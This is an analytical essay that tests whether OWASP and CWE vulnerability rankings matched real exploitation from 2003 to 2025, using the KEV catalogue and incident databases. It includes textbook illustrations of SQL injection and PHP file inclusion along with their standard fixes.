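# Did Ranked Vulnerability Lists Predict Real Exploitation, and What Does Their Record Imply for AI Risk Taxonomies?

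## What the lists rank, and how to check them against exploitation

A ranked vulnerability list ranks the kinds of software flaw that its publishers consider most serious. The best known is the OWASP Top 10. According to Splunk's *The OWASP Top 10 Explained*, OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project) is an international non-profit founded in 2001. It began the Top 10 in 2003 to give developers a starting point for secure development. The list covers web applications, programs that people use through a browser, such as an online shop. Its eighth edition came out in 2025.

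Researchers, companies and public bodies now write similar lists for the risks of AI systems, which have a shorter record of past cases than software does. Since 2021 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has published a catalogue of software flaws that attackers have used, and private firms keep larger catalogues. These catalogues make it possible to check whether the software lists pointed to the flaws that attackers later used. The comparison is indirect, because OWASP does not build its list by counting attacks.

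### One flaw, from weakness to catalogue entry

Many applications query their databases in SQL. An online shop, for example, might look up a customer's orders by inserting the visitor's input into a query such as `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '...'`. A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every customer's orders. This attack is called SQL injection. It works because the programmer mixed data and commands in one string. The standard fix is a parameterised query, which sends them to the database separately.

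A weakness is a type of flaw, such as SQL injection. The non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue that gives each type a number, and SQL injection is CWE-89. A vulnerability is one instance of a weakness in one product. For example, FortiWeb, Fortinet's firewall for web applications, had an SQL injection vulnerability numbered CVE-2025-25257. That number comes from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public list of such instances. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) reports that the list held 418,263 records in November 2026. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) links CVE numbers to CWE numbers, so researchers can turn a tally of attacks on products into a tally by weakness.

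The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10, based partly on how easy it would be to exploit (such as whether an attacker can reach it over the network and whether they need a password) and partly on how bad the result would be. The score is an estimate about a hypothetical attack, so a flaw can score close to 10 even if no one ever exploits it.

Exploitation is the use of a vulnerability in a real attack. CISA lists exploited vulnerabilities in its *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, or KEV catalogue. The entry for the FortiWeb flaw describes an attacker running unauthorised SQL commands through crafted web requests, without logging in. To be listed, a vulnerability must have a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy such as a patch, as CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* explains.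 Failed attempts count as exploitation, and so do attacks on honeypots, which are decoy machines that defenders set up to watch intruders. Scanning for the flaw and publishing code that would exploit it do not count. Under a directive from CISA (2026), a KEV listing is one of four factors that decide how urgently federal agencies must patch a vulnerability.

### Common, reported, exploited, damaging

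People who discuss these lists often conflate four quantities: how common a weakness is in code, how often researchers report it, how often attackers exploit it, and how much damage results. SQL injection and cross-site scripting (in which an attacker plants a script that runs in other visitors' browsers) are useful examples for distinguishing them.

Prevalence is the share of tested applications that contain a weakness at least once, so an application with 4,000 instances counts the same as one with four. For the 2025 edition, testing firms and other contributors gave OWASP results for over 2.8 million applications. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) describes cross-site scripting as high in frequency and low in impact, and SQL injection as low in frequency and high in impact.

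The number of reports is the number of CVE records, which depends a good deal on where researchers choose to look. Cross-site scripting had 25,177 records by March 2024, more than any other common weakness. Flaws that attackers have almost no reason to exploit also raise the SQL injection count. *Miggo, KEV, and FUD; They Still Don't Get It* (Jericho, 2026) describes hobby PHP software that almost nobody runs, but that beginners search for flaws to collect CVE numbers. One hobbyist's programs account for 1,215 known vulnerabilities. A single SQL injection flaw in one of these programs appears to have received two CVE numbers, and another flaw, in code shared across many of his products, received pages of them.

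Far fewer vulnerabilities are exploited than reported. Mell, Bojanova and Galhardo (2024), in *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild*, cite a figure of 2% for published vulnerabilities with observed exploits, which goes back to a 2018 report from the research firm Cyentia. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, cite a study that found 5%. VulnCheck (2026), a company that sells exploitation data, found that by the end of 2025 attackers had used 1% of the vulnerabilities numbered that year. The figures differ partly because of how long each study waited, since attackers often first exploit a flaw months or years after its publication. Even if the share is 5%, a list could describe what researchers report almost perfectly and still be wrong about attacks.

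Mell and colleagues estimated, for each of 130 common weaknesses, the chance that attackers would exploit at least one vulnerability of that type in the next 30 days. They combined published probabilities for the individual vulnerabilities as 1 − ∏(1 − p). The result correlated at 0.90 with the number of CVE records, but much of that correlation comes from the formula, so it is weaker support for counting reports than it appears. A hundred vulnerabilities with a 1% chance each give a combined chance of 63%, and any weakness with enough records ends up near certainty. Among the less reported types, a weakness with fewer records can have a higher probability. One involving how programs drop privileges had 19 records and an average probability of 0.51, while one involving integrity checks had 97 records and an average of 0.41.

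Damage is the hardest of the four to observe. Most rankings use CVSS as a proxy for it, though CISA conceded in an August 2026 review that CVSS "reflects theoretical severity, not real-world impact" (quoted in Gale, 2026, *What CISA's FY2024-2025 Vulnerability Review Means for Runtime Security*). Breach reports give more direct evidence of damage, but they often leave out the flaw behind each incident.

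OWASP combines prevalence with average CVSS scores for ease of exploit and impact, and uses a survey of practitioners to promote two categories that the data may understate. MITRE's CWE Top 25, the other prominent list, combines the number of reports with average CVSS scores. Neither formula includes a count of attacks, so the idea that higher-ranked entries are exploited more is a hypothesis that needs testing.

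### Three tests

Coverage is the share of observed exploitation that falls under some item on the list. Rank agreement is how closely the list's order matches the order by number of attacks. The usual measure is Spearman's correlation, ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of items and *d* is the difference between an item's positions in the two orders. It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when they are reversed, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Lead time is the time from an item's first appearance on the list to the first major attack of that kind, and is negative if the attack came first.

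Suppose a list published in January 2020 had five items, and investigators recorded 200 attacks in 2021. Twenty of those attacks used flaws in third-party software components, a category missing from the list.

| Item | List rank | Attacks in 2021 | Rank by attacks | *d*² | First major attack | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-site scripting | 1 | 10 | 5 | 16 | July 2019 | −6 months |
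| SQL injection | 2 | 50 | 2 | 0 | January 2017 | −36 months |
| Weak login checks | 3 | 20 | 4 | 1 | January 2018 | −24 months |
| Path traversal (reading files outside the permitted folder) | 4 | 30 | 3 | 1 | July 2020 | +6 months |
| Unsafe file upload | 5 | 70 | 1 | 16 | January 2021 | +12 months |

Coverage is 180 out of 200, or 90%, which is very good. The squared differences add up to 34, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 34)/(5 × 24) = −0.7, which is very poor. A company working down from the top would have started with the weakness that attackers used least and reached the one they used most last. Lead time is mixed. Attacks came first for three of the five items, and the median lead time is −6 months. The publishers did warn about unsafe file upload, which became the biggest problem, by listing it a year before its first major attack, but they ranked it last.

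Coverage is the easiest test to pass, because a publisher can raise it by widening the categories. A list with the single item "software flaws" would score 100%. The ten categories of the 2025 OWASP list include 248 of the 968 weakness types in the CWE catalogue, about a quarter, so a coverage figure for it means little without an estimate of what an equally broad list would have covered.

Rank agreement has the opposite problem of being noisy for short lists. Of the 120 possible orders of five items, 14 would do as badly as the invented list or worse, so a random order would do at least this badly about 12% of the time. Real data can also be thin. MITRE had 182 records when it ranked weaknesses by their appearance in the KEV catalogue, and its *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* warns that below tenth place a single record can change the order.

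### What the exploitation records miss

A KEV entry records when CISA accepted the evidence of exploitation, but not how many attacks took place or whether they continue. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) calls the catalogue "a timestamp and not a timeline" and tries to track later activity with data from a security firm. Of the 1,526 vulnerabilities in the catalogue in February 2026, 991 showed some exploitation activity over the previous 12 months. Attacks on the other 535 may have stopped, or the firm's sensors may have been unable to detect them. Nearly half of the 991 were in a "persistent" group, with activity on 96% of days on average. Measuring coverage by counting KEV entries gives a flaw that attackers use daily the same weight as one they tried once.

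The catalogue is also incomplete, though the size of the gap is disputed. In November 2025, the security company Miggo put it at 88%. Miggo's *Missing 88% of Exploits* examined more than 24,000 GitHub advisories about open-source software and found 572 vulnerabilities with public exploit code, of which only 69 were in the KEV catalogue. Those 69 included 68 of the 407 vulnerabilities with working exploits and 1 of the 165 with only demonstrations (Cybersecurity Dive, 2025).

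But Miggo counted published code, which CISA's criteria deliberately exclude. Miggo concedes that a public exploit does not guarantee that anyone has attempted an attack, yet it writes that the catalogue "missed" 88% of real exploits. As Jericho objects, publishing an exploit is different from using one in an attack, so the 88% does not estimate how many exploited flaws are missing from the catalogue. Miggo also sells a defence that works without any such catalogue, and its report ends by recommending that kind of defence.

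VulnCheck also has a commercial interest, but it counts evidence of attacks. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the company found first evidence of exploitation for 884 vulnerabilities in 2025, while CISA added 245 to its KEV catalogue that year. VulnCheck also runs real vulnerable machines as bait. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) reports that attackers exploited 61 newly listed vulnerabilities on these machines in the first half of 2026, and that only 12 of those had reached the KEV catalogue.

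For testing the lists, which exploited vulnerabilities the KEV catalogue misses matters more than how many. CISA concentrates on products that matter to the US government and to critical infrastructure. A third of VulnCheck's additions in early 2026 concerned content management systems, largely WordPress plugins. A flaw in code that a bank wrote for its own website normally never gets a CVE number, so it can't enter the catalogue. The KEV catalogue therefore probably undercounts attacks on web applications, which are the subject of the OWASP list.

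Exploitation dates are less reliable than counts. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy gathered the earliest evidence of exploitation for 3,756 vulnerabilities from several catalogues and other sources. For 2,401 of them, the date was only the day a catalogue listed the vulnerability. Of all 3,756 dates, 1,041 fell on days when a catalogue listed or imported a backlog. CISA's catalogue, for example, opened on 3 November 2021 with 287 vulnerabilities, many of which attackers had been using for years. Dating attacks too late overstates lead time, which makes the lists look better than they are. For anything before late 2021, lead time has to be worked out from accounts of individual attacks.

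The link from vulnerability to weakness is also unreliable. *Unveiling Hidden Links Between Unseen Security Entities* (2024) found no CWE number for 25% of the vulnerabilities in the NVD. Where the NVD and the software company Red Hat had both assigned one, they disagreed in 44% of cases. Some of those disagreements are harmless, because one chose a general type and the other a specific type within it. Many of the disagreements won't affect a list of broad categories like OWASP's, since both types fall in the same category, but they can affect a ranking of individual weaknesses.

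### Whether forecasting is the right standard

The main objection to checking the lists against exploitation is that OWASP never promised a forecast. OWASP calls the Top 10 a "standard awareness document" that represents a broad consensus about the most critical risks. On that view, the list succeeds if developers learn what SQL injection is, and it doesn't matter whether SQL injection belonged in third or fifth place in a given year. OWASP also acknowledges that its test data are backward-looking, which is why it holds the survey.

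On the same page, OWASP tells companies to adopt the list and start making sure that their applications minimise the listed risks. It acknowledges that the list has become a "pseudo standard", a baseline for compliance, education and vendors' tools. CISA encourages organisations to use MITRE's list in the same way, and CISA's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) presents it as the most critical weaknesses that adversaries exploit. A company with a limited budget that fixes the listed weaknesses first is predicting that they will matter more than the unlisted ones, whether or not OWASP calls this a prediction.

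The objection does affect how strict each test should be. For a list used to plan a training course, coverage matters but rank agreement hardly does, because the course mainly needs to include the right topics. Rank agreement matters for a security team that works through the list in order.

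## The OWASP Top 10 from 2003 to 2013, compared with early attack records

OWASP published the first five editions of the Top 10 in 2003, 2004, 2007, 2010 and 2013. The KEV catalogue didn't exist yet, so these editions can only be checked against records that volunteers and security companies kept at the time: defacements, honeypot traffic, breach investigations and news reports of hacked websites. These records often conflict because their compilers counted different things.

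### How OWASP made the first five editions

The consultancy Aspect Security started the list and led it throughout the decade, with Jeff Williams and Dave Wichers as the main authors. The 2003 edition began with MITRE's CVE data, according to OWASP's *Top 10 2013/ProjectMethodology*. The 2004 edition, a minor update, mixed weaknesses, such as broken access control, with attacks, such as denial of service (making a site unavailable, usually by flooding it with traffic).

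Andrew van der Stock led a complete rewrite of the list in 2007. According to OWASP's *Top 10 2007-Methodology* (2007), OWASP took MITRE's counts of CVE records by type for 2006 and picked out the top ten for web applications. The first three items kept MITRE's order. The main exception was cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in visitor's browser send another site a request the visitor never intended, such as a bank transfer. It ranked 36th in the counts, but OWASP put it fifth. There was a case for ranking it higher, because MITRE's *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE* reports that consultants regularly found it in their clients' applications, even though it made up less than 0.1% of the 2006 records.

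OWASP acknowledged that this method favoured whatever researchers were discovering, but argued that attackers, at least unskilled ones, find flaws in a similar way. MITRE noted that even in 2006, many of the reports came from beginners testing little-used amateur software, which gives a reason to doubt this. It also suggested linking its counts to incident databases to see which types of flaw attackers were using.

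In 2010, OWASP switched from ranking by frequency to ranking by estimated risk. OWASP (2010) scored each item on how easy it was to exploit, how prevalent it was, how easy it was to detect and how bad the technical impact would be, with 1 as the worst score and 3 normally the mildest. The formula was

risk = (exploitability + prevalence + detectability) / 3 × impact,

so a lower result meant a higher risk. Injection came out worst, at (1 + 2 + 2)/3 × 1 = 1.67. Prevalence came from averaging data from Aspect Security, MITRE and two other firms. The other three scores were professional opinion.

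OWASP could adjust the formula's inputs to fit an order it preferred. Its Swedish chapter worked through the arithmetic in comments on the draft, which OWASP (2010) published. Lower scores meant greater risk, yet the draft ranked cross-site scripting second with a score of 2.67, ahead of broken authentication (flaws in logins and sessions) with 2.00. The final edition kept cross-site scripting second but gave it a prevalence score of 0, which no other item received. This lowered its overall score to 2.00, level with authentication. OWASP may have had good reasons to think cross-site scripting exceptionally common, but the 0 looks suspiciously like an adjustment to justify the ranking.

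The formula also had no term for whether anyone would attempt the attack. OWASP said so openly, and left that judgement to each company.

The 2013 edition applied the same formula to eight datasets from seven security firms. Broken authentication overtook cross-site scripting because it had become more common in those data, though OWASP (2013) suspected that testers were just looking harder for it. OWASP also used its judgement to give outdated software libraries their own category. Its methodology page mentions attack reports only as a possible future source.

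| Item | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injection (including SQL injection) | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cross-site scripting | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Broken authentication | 3 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Security misconfiguration | 10 | – | 6 | 5 |
| Cross-site request forgery | – | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Malicious file execution | – | 3 | – | – |
| Denial of service | 9 | – | – | – |

### The removal of malicious file execution

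Many websites of the period ran on PHP, which lets one file load another. A careless programmer might write `include($_GET['page']);`, which loads whichever file is named in the visitor's request. If the visitor names a file on their own server, PHP fetches it and runs the code inside, giving the visitor control of the website. This is remote file inclusion, the main attack in the category OWASP called malicious file execution. OWASP (2007) warned that it could lead to total server compromise.

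OWASP dropped the category in 2010. It said the problem was still significant, but that large numbers of PHP applications had inflated its prevalence in 2007 and that PHP now shipped with safer default settings. Shema (2010), in *OWASP Top 10 List of Web Application Security Risks for 2010*, pointed out that a site that hadn't upgraded PHP was still highly vulnerable. OWASP's prevalence argument was also odd for that edition, since OWASP had just announced that it would no longer rank by prevalence alone.

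Attackers were still using file inclusion. Fonseca, Vieira and Madeira (2010), in *The Web Attacker Perspective*, examined over 300 real exploits and found that SQL injection and remote file inclusion were the two most common. They also found that attackers preferred easy techniques and mostly wanted administrators' passwords or full control of the server. On a honeypot run by the training company SANS, PHP file inclusion was by far the most common exploit. The honeypot imitated PHP applications, which may have attracted such exploits, but many of the attacks targeted programs it wasn't running.

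During the debate over the 2013 edition, the security specialist Paweł Krawczyk collected most of the other available figures in *Most common attacks on web applications* (ipsec.pl, 2013). He warned that the datasets were very different and often not directly comparable, though he thought that most of them gave a fairly good picture of real attacks. The datasets include defacements from Zone-H, an archive to which attackers report their own work; two sets of figures from the security company Trustwave; attempted attacks detected by Imperva, another security company; and the Web Hacking Incident Database (WHID), which volunteers compiled from news reports.

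| Record | What it counts | File inclusion | SQL injection | Cross-site scripting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zone-H, December 2012 to February 2013 | Over 90,000 defacements | 53.5% | 10.1% | Not listed |
| Trustwave honeypots | Attempts to recruit servers into botnets | 29.9% | 1.8% | Not listed |
| Trustwave investigations | 450 data breaches | 2% (remote only) | 26% | Not listed |
| Imperva | Attempted attacks on websites | 16.3% | 14% | 37.1% |
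| WHID | About 1,300 news reports since 2000 | Not in top ten | 24% | 8.9% |

(Krawczyk's table for Imperva also has a line for "remote access" at 47%. The same line appears in the table of Trustwave's investigations, and the other Imperva figures add up to 100% without it, so it is probably a copying error.)

The Zone-H figure looks like strong evidence against the removal. Three years after OWASP dropped the category, file inclusion accounted for more than half of reported defacements. Its lead over SQL injection had also grown. *The Web Hacking Incidents Database (WHID)* (Barnett, 2009) reproduces Zone-H's 2007 counts of 61,011 cases of file inclusion and 35,407 of SQL injection, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. By early 2013 the ratio was more than 5 to 1.

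But Zone-H combines remote inclusion with local inclusion, in which the attacker names a file that is already on the server. PHP's safer settings block only the remote kind. Local inclusion can also run an attacker's own code, as Andre Gironda noted in his comments on the 2010 draft. The attacker sends a request containing PHP code, the server writes the request to its log, and the attacker then includes the log, which runs the code.

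In Trustwave's honeypot data, remote inclusion made up only 2.6% of the recruitment attempts and local inclusion 25.9%. The largest share, 59.4%, targeted a flaw in TimThumb, an image-resizing script for WordPress. The flaw let attackers make the script download a PHP file and store it where the server would run it. We would expect this pattern if the new settings had largely worked and attackers had moved to related flaws with the same result. OWASP may therefore have been right about remote inclusion but wrong to drop the category, which it had defined in 2007 to include any framework that accepts filenames or files from users.

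These shares aren't stable, though. Trustwave (2012) recorded an 86% fall in remote inclusion attacks on its honeypots between December 2011 and January 2012, while local inclusion attacks increased. In Imperva's data, path traversal made up 37% of attacks in an earlier report, according to Dark Reading's *New study show directory traversal, XSS most common attacks, not SQL injection*, and 22% in the report that Krawczyk used.

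Trustwave's breach investigations better support OWASP's decision to remove file inclusion. Attackers got in through SQL injection in 26% of them and through remote file inclusion in 2%. Spammers can use almost any server, so they can try one simple exploit everywhere, whereas credit card thieves need the database behind a particular shop, which SQL injection reaches directly. Removing file inclusion was therefore a worse mistake for owners of small websites than for retailers.

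### Did other items on the 2010 list cover it?

The 2010 list arguably still covered these attacks under other names. MITRE's *Weaknesses in OWASP Top Ten (2010)* places path traversal, the usual route to local file inclusion, under the fourth item, insecure direct object references. For that item, OWASP advised letting visitors choose from a fixed set of numbered options instead of naming a file or record directly, which would also have prevented file inclusion. An outdated copy of PHP or TimThumb falls under the sixth item, security misconfiguration, where OWASP included keeping software up to date.

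A developer would have had trouble working this out from the document. OWASP's example of an insecure direct object reference was a customer who changes an account number to see someone else's account, and it rated the impact as moderate. The example doesn't suggest that an attacker could take over the server. James Hu, another commenter on the draft, called it confusing to put path traversal in this category and wanted it under injection. OWASP also listed malicious file execution among "additional risks" at the back, which suggests that it didn't think the ten items fully covered the problem. The defence works for someone classifying attacks after the fact, but not for a developer deciding what to fix.

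### The Web Hacking Incident Database

WHID was a project of the Web Application Security Consortium, and Ryan Barnett led it from 2009 or earlier. Volunteers recorded publicly reported incidents and classified each by attack method, outcome and type of victim. For 2010, the project published its own top ten of exploited weaknesses. SANS (2010) printed the mid-year version beside the OWASP list, and the table below uses the year-end version from Trustwave's *WASC WHID Semi-Annual Report for 2010*. The pairings are approximate, and each OWASP item is matched only once.

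| WHID rank | Exploited weakness (typical attacks) | Closest OWASP 2010 item | OWASP rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No limits on automated requests (password guessing, denial of service) | None | – |
| 2 | Unsafe output (cross-site scripting, planted malware) | Cross-site scripting | 2 |
| 3 | Unsafe input (SQL injection) | Injection | 1 |
| 4 | Weak authentication (stolen credentials, banking trojans) | Broken authentication, in part | 3 |
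| 5 | Misconfiguration (detailed error messages) | Security misconfiguration | 6 |
| 6 | Weak process checks (request forgery, DNS hijacking) | Cross-site request forgery | 5 |
| 7 | Weak authorisation (guessing hidden addresses) | Failure to restrict URL access | 8 |
| 8 | Abuse of normal functions (click fraud) | None of its own | – |
| 9 | Weak password recovery (guessing) | None of its own | – |
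| 10 | Search engines indexing private pages | None | – |

The top weakness in the incidents was not on OWASP's list. Denial of service had been ninth in 2004, but OWASP dropped it in 2007 because it ranked only 17th in MITRE's counts of CVE records. Those records were a poor guide to denial of service, because a flood of traffic can take down a site even when there is no product flaw for a researcher to report. In the second half of 2010, denial of service became the most common attack method in WHID, largely because of the hacker collective Anonymous's campaigns over piracy and WikiLeaks.

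Password guessing more clearly belongs on a list for developers than floods do, since floods are arguably a problem for network engineers. In one of the 2009 incidents that Barnett describes, Twitter did not block repeated failed logins, so an attacker guessed the password of an administrator who could reset other people's passwords. The attacker took over 33 accounts, including President Obama's. Developers can limit login attempts with a few lines of code, yet OWASP mentioned "insufficient anti-automation" only among its additional risks.

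The match on authentication is also weaker than it looks. OWASP's item covered mistakes in the application, such as sessions that never expire. Many of the WHID cases involved banking trojans, malicious programs that steal passwords from the customer's computer, so the attacks could have succeeded even if the bank's website had no flaws. Many recent breaches also involve stolen credentials.

Injection and cross-site scripting were near the top of both lists. The other records largely support the high ranking for SQL injection, which was one of the two most common exploits in the study by Fonseca and colleagues and the most common web attack in Trustwave's breach investigations. The evidence for cross-site scripting is weaker. WHID's second category includes planted malware, which attackers often planted through SQL injection. Barnett describes programs that searched Google for likely targets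 and used SQL injection to add a malicious script to every text column in each site's database. When WHID's incidents up to early 2013 are counted by attack method, cross-site scripting made up 8.9% and SQL injection 24%. Barnett thought that OWASP probably overrated cross-site scripting in 2007, because it is easier to find than to exploit for profit.

### The bias of press reports

WHID could include only incidents that became public, which favours some attacks over others. Users notice when a site goes offline, and Anonymous announced its attacks. Laws and card industry rules force some companies to disclose data thefts, which pushes retailers up the rankings. A company that loses no data it must report may keep quiet about an attack or never notice it. Public accounts of a breach also often leave out the method. "Unknown" was the top attack category in the first half of 2010, according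 to Trustwave's *WASC WHID Bi-Annual Report for 2010* (2010), partly because victims hadn't kept adequate logs.

The volunteers also mostly read English, and they left out most mass defacements. They counted each campaign they included once, even if it hit tens of thousands of servers. This probably explains much of why file inclusion dominates Zone-H but doesn't appear in WHID's top ten.

WHID's counts are also small, with 57 incidents for 2008, 44 for the first half of 2009 and 75 for the second half of 2010. Barnett himself called the figures statistically insignificant. The Anonymous campaigns were enough to move missing limits on automation from second place to first between the two 2010 reports. WHID is good evidence that a type of attack happened and caused harm, but poor evidence for whether that type should rank sixth or eighth.

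### Coverage, rank agreement and lead time

WHID's ten most common attack methods make up 80% of its incidents up to early 2013. If password guessing, stolen credentials and banking trojans count as uncovered, the 2010 list covers methods that account for about 44 of those 80 percentage points, or 55%. Excluding denial of service from the total raises this to 79%. With denial of service included, the 2004 edition covers about 84%, mainly because it still listed denial of service. For Zone-H's defacements, the 2010 list's coverage is either 19% or 73%, depending on whether file inclusion counts as an insecure direct object reference. So OWASP covered most of the attacks that exploit a mistake in the application, if its categories are read broadly.

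The two 2010 lists rank the items they share in a similar order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.89 across the six matched pairs. That figure excludes missing limits on automation, which ranked first among the incidents, and four OWASP items without a match, including insecure direct object references, which ranked fourth. Placing each unmatched item joint last on the list that lacks it gives a correlation of only 0.33 across all 14 items. This method is crude, but 0.89 certainly overstates the agreement. OWASP did better on injection, which it moved from sixth in 2004 to first in 2010, roughly matching its rank in the breach evidence.

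The OWASP lists gave little advance warning of attacks. *Web Server Botnets and Server Farms as Attack Platforms* (Evron, 2007) described attackers using file inclusion to build botnets in February 2007, and a post on the Bugtraq mailing list had described attacks on a massive scale the month before. MITRE's report for 2006, the source for OWASP's 2007 ranking, already linked the rise in file inclusion to botnets. OWASP was therefore reacting to attacks under way, and it removed file inclusion from the list while they continued. It also removed denial of service three years before the Anonymous campaigns.

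This follows largely from the method. A list based on counts of known flaws can't include an item until researchers have found many examples, and by then attackers have often found them too. OWASP could only warn of a flaw before attackers exploited it by overruling the data, as it did with cross-site request forgery in 2007. The expected attacks were slow to come. The Swedish chapter wrote in its comments on the 2010 draft that request forgery hadn't become the problem it had anticipated, and by early 2013 it accounted for 1.9% of WHID's incidents. OWASP moved it down to eighth that year and later dropped it. The new category for outdated libraries was also a judgement of this kind. OWASP had already described an attack through an unpatched web framework, such as Struts or Spring, in the 2010 edition, but only as an example under misconfiguration.

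## The OWASP Top 10 from 2017 to 2025: test data, expert votes and major attacks

In April 2017, OWASP published a draft of the sixth edition. The project's leaders had added two items mainly on their own judgement, as they had with outdated libraries in 2013. This time they lost the leadership of the project because of the reaction, and OWASP began to let practitioners vote on which risks were missing from its data. The vote results make it possible to check the experts' choices separately from the rest of the list.

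### The rejected draft of 2017

One new item, "insufficient attack protection", treated an application as flawed if it could not detect, block and respond to attacks. Jeff Williams, who had led the list with Dave Wichers since it began, was also chief technology officer of Contrast Security, which sold a product that runs inside an application and blocks attacks on it. TechBeacon's *OWASP Top Ten update* reports that Williams promoted this product as a way to meet the new requirement, and that Wichers's company, Aspect Security, was a Contrast customer.

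James Kettle of the testing company PortSwigger told TechBeacon there was "a fair amount of evidence" that the item was a cynical attempt to sell products. Johansson (2018), in *OWASP Top 10 2017*, summarised the complaint as "failure to buy a tool". The most persuasive critic was Waratek, which asked OWASP to remove the item even though it sold such products and could have profited from the item. The company argued that the lack of a product is not a vulnerability, and that even the appearance of a conflict of interest would damage the list's credibility.

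Williams defended the item in Contrast Security's *Adding "A7: Insufficient Attack Protection" to the OWASP Top 10*. He argued that experts had always been able to add risks to the list before the data supported them, as they did with cross-site request forgery in 2007 and vulnerable libraries in 2013. He wrote that people had also accused Aspect of self-interest in 2013, and that Aspect and Contrast gained far more from undisputed items such as SQL injection. The OWASP employee who oversaw its projects called the draft the most open release he had seen since 2008 and said he had found no violation of the rules.

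None of this establishes Williams's motives, but he had a conflict of interest whatever they were, because he had helped write a requirement and his company sold a way to meet it. His precedent from 2013 was still a good one, as the Equifax breach soon showed.

Participants at an OWASP summit in June rejected the draft. Wichers and Williams stood down, and Andrew van der Stock, who had led the 2007 rewrite, took over. The new team reopened the call for data and ran a survey to choose up to two "forward looking" items. OWASP released the final edition in November 2017, based on test results from about 114,000 applications and 516 survey responses. The 2021 and 2025 editions also took eight items from the data and two from the survey.

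One of the two items chosen in 2017 was "insufficient logging and monitoring". Johansson describes it as "a missing or ineffective control", and critics had objected to the rejected item for being the same thing. They seem to have objected less once no vendor had proposed the item and several hundred people had voted.

### What changed on the list

An asterisk marks an item that OWASP credits to the survey.

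| Item | 2017 | 2021 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injection | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Broken authentication | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Sensitive data exposure (later cryptographic failures) | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| XML external entities (a flaw in reading XML files) | 4 | Merged into misconfiguration | – |
| Broken access control | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Security misconfiguration | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Cross-site scripting | 7 | Merged into injection | – |
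| Insecure deserialization | 8* | Merged into integrity failures | – |
| Vulnerable components (later supply chain failures) | 9 | 6 | 3* |
| Insufficient logging | 10* | 9* | 9* |
| Insecure design | – | 4 | 6 |
| Software and data integrity failures | – | 8 | 8 |
| Server-side request forgery | – | 10* | Merged into access control |
| Mishandling of exceptional conditions | – | – | 10 |

OWASP merged cross-site scripting and server-side request forgery into broader items, and it still describes cross-site scripting as frequent. Tanya Janca, a lead author of the 2025 edition, nevertheless says in Stack Overflow's *Making the OWASP top ten in the vibe code era* (2026) that both fell off the list because the industry had responded to the warnings. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) criticises the trend towards broader categories, noting that half of them now cover more than 30 weakness types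 each. Merging keeps coverage high but makes it harder to tell whether OWASP was right about any particular weakness.

### How OWASP ranks the items now

OWASP began the 2025 edition by calculating the prevalence of each weakness from contributors' yearly test results since 2021. It grouped the weaknesses into categories of at most 40 each. On average, 3.73% of the tested applications had a weakness from the broken access control category, 3.00% had one from misconfiguration and 3.80% had one from cryptographic failures.

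OWASP then averaged the CVSS scores for exploitability and impact across the CVE records for each weakness. Older records often have only version 2 scores, so OWASP averaged versions 2 and 3 separately and weighted each average by its version's share of the records. Suppose 60 of a weakness's 100 records have version 3 exploitability scores that average 3.0, and the other 40 have only version 2 scores, which average 2.5. The weakness's exploitability score is 0.6 × 3.0 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 2.8.

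This weighting leaves a bias in the impact scores. OWASP found that these scores are almost 1.5 points higher on average in version 3, so a weakness reported mostly in recent years will look more damaging than an equally bad one with older records.

Prevalence makes up half of the risk calculation and the CVSS averages make up the other half. The edition's introduction doesn't give the formula that combines them, but prevalence alone doesn't decide the order, since misconfiguration ranks above cryptographic failures despite its lower percentage. OWASP ranked 12 categories this way and then let the survey promote two. The survey had 221 respondents, according to longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*, fewer than half as many as in 2017.

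The "exploitability" score rates how easy a vulnerability is to attack, not how often it is attacked. *Anatomy of the KEV Catalog*, an analysis by the network security company Aviatrix, shows how much the two can differ. Of the 1,612 vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue on 5 June 2026, 1,513 were of low complexity, so attackers do prefer easy flaws. But the NVD had published 200,630 vulnerabilities since the start of 2021. Even if only a tenth of those were easy to attack, CISA would have no record of exploitation for more than nine in ten of the easy ones.

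The calculation also combines data on different kinds of software. OWASP uses test data for how common a weakness is and CVE records for how severe it is. Janca says the test data are meant to reveal patterns in custom software, while CVE records mostly concern published products.

### Why the data lag

OWASP says that examining its test data is "essentially looking into the past". Researchers must first discover a new type of flaw and work out how to test for it. Vendors then build the test into their tools, which takes anything from weeks to years, and run it on many applications. By the time anyone can reliably test for a weakness at scale, OWASP writes, "years may have passed". The three or four years between editions add to the delay. Risks that no automated test can find may never appear in the data.

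Janca told Stack Overflow that she would rather have companies' post-mortem reports on their security incidents, because she cares about "what is getting in", not what a scanner finds. The reports would show, for instance, whether a developer wrote an injection flaw or imported it with someone else's code. Companies rarely share such reports, and many have none to share. When she asked an audience of application security specialists who was having software security incidents, about a third raised their hands. She suspects the rest were having them without noticing.

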